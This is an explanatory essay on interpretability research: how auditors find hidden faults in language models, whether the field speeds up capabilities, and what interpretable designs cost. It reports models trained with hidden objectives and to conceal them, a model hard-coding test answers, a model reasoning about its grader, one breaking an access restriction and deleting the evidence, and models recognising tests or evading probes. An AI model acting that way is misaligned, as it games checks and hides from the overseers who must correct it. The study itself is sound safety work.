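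Researchers found the first clue simply by counting mentions of goblins. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in any other. The researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without creatures. The reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

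That did not explain the goblins in everyone else's conversations. The researchers tracked the habit through training and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. They also found many mentions of creatures in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks there was a feedback loop in which training rewarded some answers that mentioned goblins, the model produced more of them, and some of those became training data. More than ten years earlier, Sculley and colleagues had listed such loops as a form of hidden technical debt in machine learning.

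OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex. About four months had passed since the first measurement, and for most of that time, probably, no one was looking for the cause. In the simple model of time, a late diagnosis can harm the next round as well as the current one.

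The researchers found the source of the goblins by using records of what the model had written and how each reward had scored it, without looking inside a network. The hard part was what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity, people's limited understanding of how training produced the weights, and good records reduced it.

### Auditing games

Neither company's account mentions interpretability tools, so we can't tell from these cases whether such tools would have shortened the searches. Researchers use *auditing games* to test whether the tools speed up a search. One group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

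*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the automatic graders used in training would score highly. It believed they rewarded odd choices, so it had many peculiar habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Auditors had to find the objective behind these habits. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

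The result shows that access matters, but not how much of the difference came from interpretability. The losing team also lacked the training data, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of the tools from the skill of the people using them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in later experiments with the game, some interpretability tools helped an auditor win by helping it trace odd behaviour back to the training data. That approach may not work for a real fault, because the relevant data may be very rare, or no particular data may be responsible.

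Anthropic therefore tried the game again without the training data, using a new tool. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, turns a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, into sentences. One copy of the model takes in the activations at some point in the text and writes a description of them. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate. The idea is that the second copy can only reconstruct the activations well if the description contains much of the information in them.

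An auditor found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

A broader comparison was less favourable to interpretability. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour to some models with example conversations and to others with invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

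An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It stopped after writing 25,000 tokens and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Some of the results were:

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Converse with the model | 35.5% |
| Also converse with a version steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Also read reports from Petri, an automatic auditor | 30.9% |
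| Also get many answers whose opening words it had supplied | 51.6% |
| Also get the model to write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Also get the model to continue many passages of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools used a second model to write a wide range of prompts and did not use the internals of the model being tested. The honesty tool was one of five that did use them, and it hindered the search because the steered model often reported faults it didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

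On average, the five internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points compared with conversation alone. Auditors most need help with models like these, which hide their faults well.

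Internal tools could still help a lot in a particular search. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when someone raised specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by talking to the model. It succeeded in eight with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to break activations down into separate concepts, because concepts such as AI governance kept appearing and gave the agent ideas for what to ask about. However, two of the outside tools succeeded in 15.

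Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can find relevant evidence without helping an agent identify the fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is very close to the fault, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger investigator might have made the connection. These planted faults may also have been easier to detect than accidental ones, though.

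### Diagnosis in real models

The clearest success with an accidental fault involves Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one example, someone wrote that they were awake at 3 a.m., drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

In the model's system card, Anthropic describes using a sparse autoencoder and an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe activations in words. Both indicated that Opus 4.6 had taken the writer for a Russian speaker by the time it reached the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the model represented the language internally long before using it. These findings explained what the model had inferred, but not why it then stopped using English. Three months later, Anthropic reported that NLAs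 had helped its researchers find the training data that caused the switching.

Engineers can change data, so finding the data makes this case more useful than most demonstrations of interpretability, which only describe what happened inside the model. The announcement doesn't give how long the search took, and searching the training data for mismatched languages might have worked as well.

Another investigation of Opus 4.6 shows why one interpretability tool may not be enough. A calculator gave the model the wrong answer to a math problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model reported that the calculator had returned 491. Concepts related to deception were active inside the model, so Anthropic's researchers suspected a deliberate lie. They built an *attribution graph*, which traces how some internal concepts contribute to others and to the output. They found that the model had already worked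 out 491 while reading the question, and that this result had outweighed the calculator's.

So the wrong report did not begin as a deception. But concepts related to deception became active again after the model wrote 491, and an activation oracle described the response as deceptive. The researchers concluded that the model detected the discrepancy only after writing the number. An engineer who stopped at the first clue might have spent weeks training the model to be more honest, when the problem was which of two numbers it attended to.

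Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for problems that a model doesn't mention. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites two examples. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned one. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke through an access restriction and then removed the evidence, the NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

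OpenAI has traced a stranger fault to concepts inside a model. Training a model on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal concepts before and after such training. The concept that controlled the effect most strongly was one they named the "toxic persona", and they could use it to predict whether a model would misbehave. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples undid the damage. This repair is quick and requires no knowledge of the toxic persona, so the concept may be more useful for detecting the fault than for fixing it.

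### Do simpler methods work as well?

An engineer usually wants to know what would make a fault go away. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help answer that question. The researchers changed a prompt and asked a predictor whether the model's behaviour would change. None of three tools based on activations improved on a predictor that saw only the transcript. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to get better results from the tools, without success. However, similar tools had clearly helped in the researchers' auditing games with planted faults.

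Of the changes that affected the model's behaviour, only 0.6% had NLA descriptions that explicitly stated that one thing caused another. This is not surprising given how NLAs learn. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an internal state without saying what that state does. "The writer is probably Russian" may let the second copy reconstruct the state almost perfectly, but an engineer can't tell from it whether that guess is why the model answered in Russian.

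Bazzani and Mossing found the same limit in a different experiment. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the right answer, and in the last it marked a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and checked whether its answer changed, which showed whether the square had misled it. Then they asked a separate AI judge to determine whether the square had misled the model, using only an NLA's description.

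They improved NLAs in several ways, such as using activations from many layers of the network and rewarding true statements. Scores rose on most of their other tests but not on this one, and training past the first 100 steps didn't help either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better NLAs won't help much with this part of diagnosis.

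These results are somewhat less discouraging for interpretability because the experiments asked a kind of question that engineers can already answer quickly. An engineer can find out whether a different prompt would change the answer by editing the prompt and running the model again, which takes seconds. Finding out whether a model would be different without some of its training data means retraining it, which may take weeks. A tool that answered the question about training data even moderately well could save far more time, but tests on prompts can't show whether such a tool is possible.

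Simple methods also do well at *model diffing*, which means looking for differences between two versions of a model. This is the obvious thing to do when an update makes a chatbot behave oddly. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder to look for internal concepts that differ between the versions. Another has a language model read both versions' answers to the same prompts and summarise the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that the two approaches performed about equally well, and that the language model tended to describe broader differences in behaviour. The language model approach needs no access to the weights, so outsiders can use it too.

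The internal approach can also show differences that don't exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a concept for "confessing previous faults" that appears only in the newer model. That model may not use the concept, and the older one may have an equivalent that the sparse autoencoder missed. Engineers have to test each such finding, which takes up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

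Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to change its approach in late 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they had learned little from this measure, because nobody knew how much accuracy any practical purpose required. They learned more by testing the method on specific tasks. For example, they had expected it to produce classifiers that worked better on unfamiliar data, but it generally did not.

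The team still considers sparse autoencoders good for finding things nobody thought to look for. But when researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and moving on to complex ones only if those fail.

Its main example, which is also central to Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is a repair to a test. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with recognising a test by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no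 better, despite years of work on them. The researchers repaired the test while only partly understanding what was happening inside the model.

This is a success for working with a model's internals, though it counts against the more ambitious tools. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a direction may have side effects, so some of the 8% could be behaviour that the intervention caused rather than behaviour that the tests had missed.

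### A defence from inside the field

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to colleagues who think that engineers can do without this kind of understanding. Potts, the Stanford researcher who later called Cammarata's claims about clean neurons little more than a hunch, is not an uncritical supporter of the field. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, and should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on studying. He grants that pushing ahead without theory may take fewer resources for now, but he compares engineers who say they will never need theory to structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind shear.

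Potts concedes most on safety. He notes that people found ChatGPT's flattery by observing its behaviour, worked out the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by improving training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the flattery to a particular part of the network. If his own reputation depended on assessing a model's risks, he would first pay for an enormous amount of testing by people and AIs trying to make the model fail. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to stop working as the stakes rise.

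When Potts wrote this in August 2025, he could not point to a success story in safety. The Opus 4.6 language switching is now a fairly good candidate, since the fault was accidental, the model was commercial, and the search found something engineers could change. The goblins, however, followed the same pattern as the flattery. Potts's argument about the future is stronger than either case. OpenAI could count goblins because the model mentioned them in its answers, but counting words won't find a fault that a model hides during testing.

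### Has anyone measured the time saved?

None of these experiments measured how much time a tool saves. AuditBench gives every agent the same maximum number of tokens, so it measures how often a search succeeds, not how quickly. A direct test would randomly assign engineers to work with or without a tool, give both groups the same faults, and record how long they took to demonstrate the cause.

Success rates allow a rough estimate of search length. If an auditor can keep trying and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average. In Anthropic's game, that is about seven or eight attempts with NLAs and more than 33 without them. In AuditBench, it is 2.8 attempts with conversation alone and 1.7 with the best outside tool. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that every fault is equally hard to find, when more attempts won't help with a fault that a tool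 can't find at all.

They also leave out the time it takes to check the guesses. AuditBench marks its agents' guesses automatically against an answer the researchers already know, but with a real fault, somebody has to test each guess. Suppose an attempt takes an hour and produces ten guesses, each of which takes two hours to check. Every attempt then takes 21 hours, 20 of them spent checking, and the average search takes about 59 hours at AuditBench's basic success rate and 36 at its best. A tool that cut the list from ten guesses to three without losing the right one would shorten the search at the basic rate to about 20 hours, even if it never found a fault that conversation alone would have missed.

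NLAs also generate hundreds of tokens for every set of activations they describe. At 300 tokens per description, covering a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating three million tokens, and Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts. Its researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions, because a claim in any single description may be invented. One NLA description mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the original, but ruling out an invented claim about the model's reasoning takes another experiment.

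## Does interpretability research help to build more capable AI?

Some people who work on AI safety worry that interpretability research will improve models' *capabilities* (what the models can do) faster than it improves developers' control over them. They argue that someone who learns how a model works, or why it fails, may see how to design a better one. If that person publishes the finding, every developer can use it, including the least careful ones, and dangerous models may arrive sooner.

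### Should researchers publish what they find?

Nate Soares (2023), who supports interpretability research, raised a well-known version of this worry in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if researchers ever learned enough to make a real difference to safety, they would find serious improvements in capabilities first. He argued that they should then work in private, and share results within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares accepted that secrecy slows research, and thought it much more important to keep direct work on capabilities private.

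Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two safety researchers, considered the same question in April 2023 and found no general answer. They suggested deciding case by case, weighing how much a finding would help with safety against how easily someone could use it to improve capabilities. They proposed that researchers first show the riskier work to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely.

To answer this question, researchers must predict how others will use their work, which is hard. The LessWrong post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* separates small improvements to existing designs from the discovery of new ones. It argues that interpretability probably doesn't help much with small improvements, because engineers can try a change faster than they can use current tools to predict whether it will help. (A reader replied that software for visualising a training run is an exception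 and often does speed up this work.) The post is less certain about new designs. Most engineers might treat interpretability as an academic curiosity until one result improves a model's performance, and then search the whole field for more.

### Is faster but better understood AI a good trade?

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes a response to the worry that interpretability research speeds up AI development. Evan Hubinger wrote the post and warned that it was his own interpretation of the views of Olah, who founded much of interpretability research and now works at Anthropic. On this view, either interpretability has little influence on how people build AI, so it can't speed up development much, or it persuades AI researchers to work out what their software is doing, which is good for safety.

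In the discussion below the post, Hubinger compared developing AI to choosing among roads, some shorter and some safer. Companies will probably take the shortest. Interpretability may open a new road that is both shorter and safer than the others, which he would consider an improvement.

Olah added that trial and error is hard to beat as a way to design models. Designing them from an understanding of how they work would need a lot of progress before it could compete, so he expected the safety benefits to come well before any acceleration. He also said he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be speeding up capabilities. His reassurance therefore depends on facts that could have changed since 2019.

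Other readers doubted that the faster approach would stay safe. One imagined theorists explaining today's best model, and experimenters using the explanation to narrow their search for a better one. Because that search would still involve a lot of trial and error, people would end up understanding the old model but using a new one they didn't understand. This is a strong objection to Hubinger's comparison.

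As of 2019, Olah's best example of a practical success was a modest fix for the faint checkerboard pattern that image generators often left on their pictures. In 2016, he and two colleagues at Google traced the pattern to the step that enlarges an image by painting overlapping patches. If each patch is three pixels wide and the next one starts two pixels along, every second pixel in a row gets painted twice. In two dimensions, some pixels get painted four times as often as others. Enlarging the image first and then filtering it avoids the overlap. Olah noted that this fix did more to make models do what people intended than to raise a benchmark score.

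### What counts as a contribution?

A finding makes a *counterfactual* contribution if an advance comes sooner than it would have without the finding. Suppose an interpretability paper leads to a better design in March, and another team would have found the same design by trial and error in June. The paper has saved three months, however good the design is, or no time if no important model uses it.

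In an exchange on LessWrong, one participant said that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. They warned against treating the paper that introduces a technique as the main evidence that it works. Another replied that Olah's writing had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks, and had probably led to many better decisions. They compared it to a good linear algebra textbook, which surely helps machine learning research even though nobody can name an advance it caused. The first participant doubted that the intuitions people got from Olah's writing had helped much, and asked for an example.

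Claims about diffuse influence are hard to settle. In a related discussion, two people nearly bet on what good engineers would say if asked for the ten most useful things to read. One offered even odds that none of Olah's interpretability work would be among the ten most mentioned, while the other wanted odds of two to one before betting that some would. Such a survey would show what engineers find useful, but not how much time the reading saved them.

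A third participant asked how anyone outside a company could be sure of hearing about an improvement to training that began with interpretability. Companies have good reason to hide such improvements from competitors, so the published cases may understate how much interpretability research helps to build more capable AI.

### Induction heads and the search for cheaper attention

The case that most alarmed people in 2023 began with research on *attention*, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. An attention head scores earlier tokens for relevance and takes more information from those with higher scores. In 2021 and 2022, Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic described *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head finds what followed the first "Mrs" and makes "Okafor" more likely.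 The researchers argued that these heads might account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts. An attention head processing 10,000 tokens makes about 50 million comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples that number. *State-space models* avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary and updating it with each token, but in 2022 they were worse than transformers at language.

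Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues wanted to know why state-space models were worse than transformers at predicting text, and one of their tests came from the work on induction heads. They gave small models a string of random symbols in which a special symbol appeared once and then again at the end. The model had to name the symbol that followed it the first time. A transformer always succeeded, but an earlier state-space model succeeded about 36% of the time. The researchers then designed a layer called H3, which could remember one token and compare it with later ones, and it solved the test. A small model with H3 in most layers and attention in only two predicted web text better than an ordinary transformer of the same size.

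A few months later, many of the same researchers helped develop Hyena, a related design. Hyena models with a few hundred million weights matched transformers while using about 20% less computation in training.

The finding's influence on the design is unusually clear here, and concern about H3 helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. But the finding may not have saved much time. Fu and colleagues also used a second test, in which a model has to recall which items go together. Researchers had been giving neural networks versions of that test since 2014. The team already knew that attention could do something state-space models couldn't, and they might well have designed H3 without hearing of induction heads.

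Even a 20% saving would not bring powerful models forward by long. It lets a company do the work of 1.25 units of computation with one. If the company's training computation grows fourfold a year, it would reach the same point about two months later anyway:

ln(1.25) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 0.16 years

This assumes that the saving holds for much larger models, which is doubtful for Hyena. Later in 2023, Simran Arora and colleagues found that designs like it still did worse than attention on language, mostly because they were worse at recalling earlier parts of a text.

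Mamba's designers adapted H3's layer, and Mamba was more successful than H3. NVIDIA has since released language models that combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those models use something similar.

### Attention sinks

The study of a strange habit in attention has had clearer effects on real models. A head turns its scores into weights with this formula:

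weight on a token = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all the tokens)

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head has to assign weight to some tokens even when no earlier token is relevant. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that heads put much of this unneeded attention on the first few tokens of the text. They called these tokens *attention sinks*.

This explained a practical failure. To save memory during long conversations, engineers had tried discarding a model's stored information about the oldest tokens. The model's predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens were gone. Xiao and colleagues tested several alternatives on Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta. They measured its *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better:

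| What the model kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks and the last 1,020 tokens | 5.60 |

Models worked almost as well when line breaks replaced the first few tokens of the text, so they needed something in those positions, but its content made little difference. The resulting method, StreamingLLM, let existing models process up to 4 million tokens without retraining. It ran up to 22 times as fast as the other method that worked, which recalculated the recent text for every new token. But it did not give models a longer memory, because they still lost everything between the first few tokens and the recent ones.

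Developers can also remove the need for a sink when they train a model, for example by adding 1 to the bottom of the formula. If a head attends to three irrelevant tokens, each with a score of −3, the ordinary formula gives each a weight of 33%. With the extra 1, each gets about 4%, so the head contributes very little. OpenAI used a version of this, with a learned number in place of the 1, in gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025.

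Alibaba's Qwen team tried a different solution in 2025. They multiplied each head's output by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates for each token, so that the model could switch off a head whose output wasn't useful. The team compared more than 30 variants. With the best kind of gate, the share of attention going to the first token fell from about 47% to 5%, training became more stable, and test scores improved. Alibaba then used gated attention in Qwen3-Next.

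These improvements would probably have arrived without any one paper. The engineer Evan Miller proposed adding the 1 in a blog post two months before StreamingLLM appeared, and researchers at Qualcomm had already suggested gates as a way to make models easier to compress. But they had all been studying closely related oddities in attention, and that research as a whole may have saved a good deal of time.

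The case that interpretability research helped is weaker for the gates. Engineers have used gates in neural networks since the 1990s, and the Qwen team tried many positions for them before explaining why the best one worked, so trial and error might have been enough to find it.

Potts gives this kind of research as an example of interpretability leading to fundamental improvements. He concedes that much of it may be informal analysis guided by intuition, unlike the more structured work that dominates the field, but he still counts it as interpretability. Under that broad definition, the claim that interpretability has never helped capabilities looks wrong. That claim is easier to defend if interpretability means only the detailed reverse-engineering of a model. Under either definition, gated attention gives some support to the sceptical reply to Hubinger, since it improved the models without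 making their answers much easier to explain.

### Using a model's internals to train it

Goodfire has made interpretability part of training. *Reinforcement learning*, or training with reward signals, is easier for arithmetic because a program can mark the answers, but someone marking a long answer about history has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a model's own internal activity to do most of the marking.

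The researchers worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. It wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as biology and law, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with access to web search, identified the false claims. The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take Gemma's activations as input, to predict which claims Gemini would label false. When the probes flagged a claim as doubtful, Gemma kept, withdrew or corrected it. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and training rewarded those with high scores.

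The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims before any repairs, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. The other 35 came from inserting the repairs while Gemma was still writing, which seems to have led it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and inserted repairs, so training accounts for only part of the gain.

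The cost saving was larger. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 if Gemini had checked everything. The full saving is somewhat smaller because Gemini still had to label the examples used to train the probes.

Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with a simpler method, asking Gemma to grade the repairs. They had Gemma produce 256 possible repairs for each false claim and used each method to choose the best one. The repairs chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen by Gemma's grades. Gemma's activations apparently contained information about which repairs were good that its grades did not reflect.

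Whether this is progress in capabilities depends on how one measures it. A participant in the LessWrong debate argued that researchers can tell gains in capabilities from gains in safety by recording general test scores alongside measures of safety. By that standard, the method improved only safety. Gemma's score on MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by one point or less. But if the method made a legal assistant invent fewer cases, the company selling it could probably release it sooner, even if its general test scores didn't improve.

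For a large company, the method may save money more than time, since $344,064 is a small part of the cost of training a frontier model. A smaller company might be unable to do such training without the method. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, in a paper by a company that sells interpretability tools. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the results could reflect its mistakes, although the researchers checked many labels by hand. It is not publicly known whether any frontier developer trains its models this way.

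A model trained against probes may learn to produce activations that satisfy the probes while it continues to make things up. Engineers would then lose a way of monitoring the model, even if its capabilities stayed the same. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which training could not change. They found that Gemma learned the intended behaviour instead of evading the probes, but they acknowledge that more training might change this.

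### What OpenAI's interest in Goodfire suggests

Investors and AI companies expect this kind of research to be valuable. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* puts the interpretability startup's valuation at $1.25 billion in February 2026. By November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for at least four times as much. Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) account of the report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

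The price doesn't show that OpenAI expected to get more capable models. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, when, according to The Information, staff were rushing to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. A company in that position might pay a great deal to find the cause faster. An offer also reflects what the buyer hopes the team will achieve, and perhaps a wish to hire its researchers before a competitor does.

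Goodfire will work inside OpenAI as one of four outside assessors named on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of the job as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", with OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience. He thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

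The private network that Soares proposed would have limited sensitive findings to people who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Goodfire, by contrast, will give its findings first to one of the companies best able to use them for that purpose. If the findings help OpenAI fix a faulty training run sooner, they will speed up development even if they never lead to a new design.

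## What does it cost to make AI systems easier to understand?

Goodfire studies models that other companies designed mainly to perform well. A developer could instead design a model to be understood, but it might be slower or weaker. The *interpretability cost* is the extra computation such a model needs to match an ordinary model's performance, or the performance it loses with the same computation.

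### Does there have to be a cost?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that making AI systems easier to understand has no drawbacks in many cases. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her evidence mostly concerns *structured data*, which are tables whose columns already mean something to people, such as age or number of arrests.

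One example is COMPAS, the secret program for predicting reoffending, which takes more than 130 factors into account. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if they are:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three previous offences
- any age, with more than three previous offences.

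The short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

A program called CORELS found these rules by making the following sum as small as possible:

share of past cases the rules get wrong + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists of rules to try them all, but CORELS can eliminate most of them mathematically. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

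Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. Her team improved performance much more by reading their models, which helped them notice and correct errors in the data and false assumptions about it. The most accurate models they found were simple, so in this project interpretability improved accuracy.

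This evidence doesn't carry over directly to images and language. People had already sorted the Florida defendants' details into columns with clear meanings, but a photograph has only pixels. No short list of rules about single pixels can tell a cat from a car, so a network has to build its own measurements, which are harder to understand. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

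### Language models made mostly of zeros

A neuron in an ordinary language model may be connected to thousands of internal values, which makes its calculations hard to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models with nearly all of these connections removed (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They removed more weights over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models.

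The researchers trained the models on Python code. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a line, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do each task. These parts, or *circuits*, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task, the model became much worse at that task.

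One circuit, which has nine connections, determines whether the model closes a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested inside other lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close the list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Studying the circuit let the researchers find the fault before a test or a user revealed it.

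Such models, in which most weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of the same ability. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the parts that do this can carry out about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Scattered weights don't form solid blocks, so the chip either multiplies mostly zeros or uses its slower parts. Gao and colleagues expect to remove some of this waste, but they think even specially designed chips could not make these models as efficient as ordinary ones.

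The scaling formula from Hoffmann and colleagues can convert this extra computation into lost performance. Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. If a company spent the same amount on a design that needed 100 times as much computation, its model would perform like an ordinary one trained with a hundredth of that amount:

| Computation needed, compared with an ordinary design | Ordinary model with the same performance | Predicted loss |
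|---|---|---|
| The same | 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.97 |
| 100 times as much | 7 billion weights, 140 billion tokens | 2.17 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.2 billion weights, 44 billion tokens | 2.35 |

The cost can also be expressed as a delay. If a company's training computation grows fourfold a year, it would have to wait 3.3 years to match today's ordinary model with a design that needs 100 times as much:

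ln(100) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 3.3 years

For 1,000 times as much compute, the wait is five years. Both calculations assume that a ratio measured on small models trained on Python code would hold for large language models. Gao and colleagues have not yet found a way to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Understanding a model also takes a lot of people's time. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, and each took about a day. At that rate, one person would need about 40 working years to explain 10,000 behaviours. Automation may help, because *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

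A company could avoid most of the running cost of a sparse model by using it only for research and answering users with an ordinary model, which is cheaper to run. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with converters that translated between their internal values. By changing one value in a sparse model and translating the change, they made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the wrong quotation mark. They suggest using this method for a narrow but important subject, such as deception.

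### Answers built from named concepts

The company Guide Labs has tried a much cheaper design. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights and an extra layer just before the output. This layer splits the model's internal state into three parts:

internal state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model calculates a score for each possible word from this state by multiplying and adding, so engineers can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

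To get these concepts, Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained another model to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. Steerling learned to detect the labelled concepts while learning to predict text.

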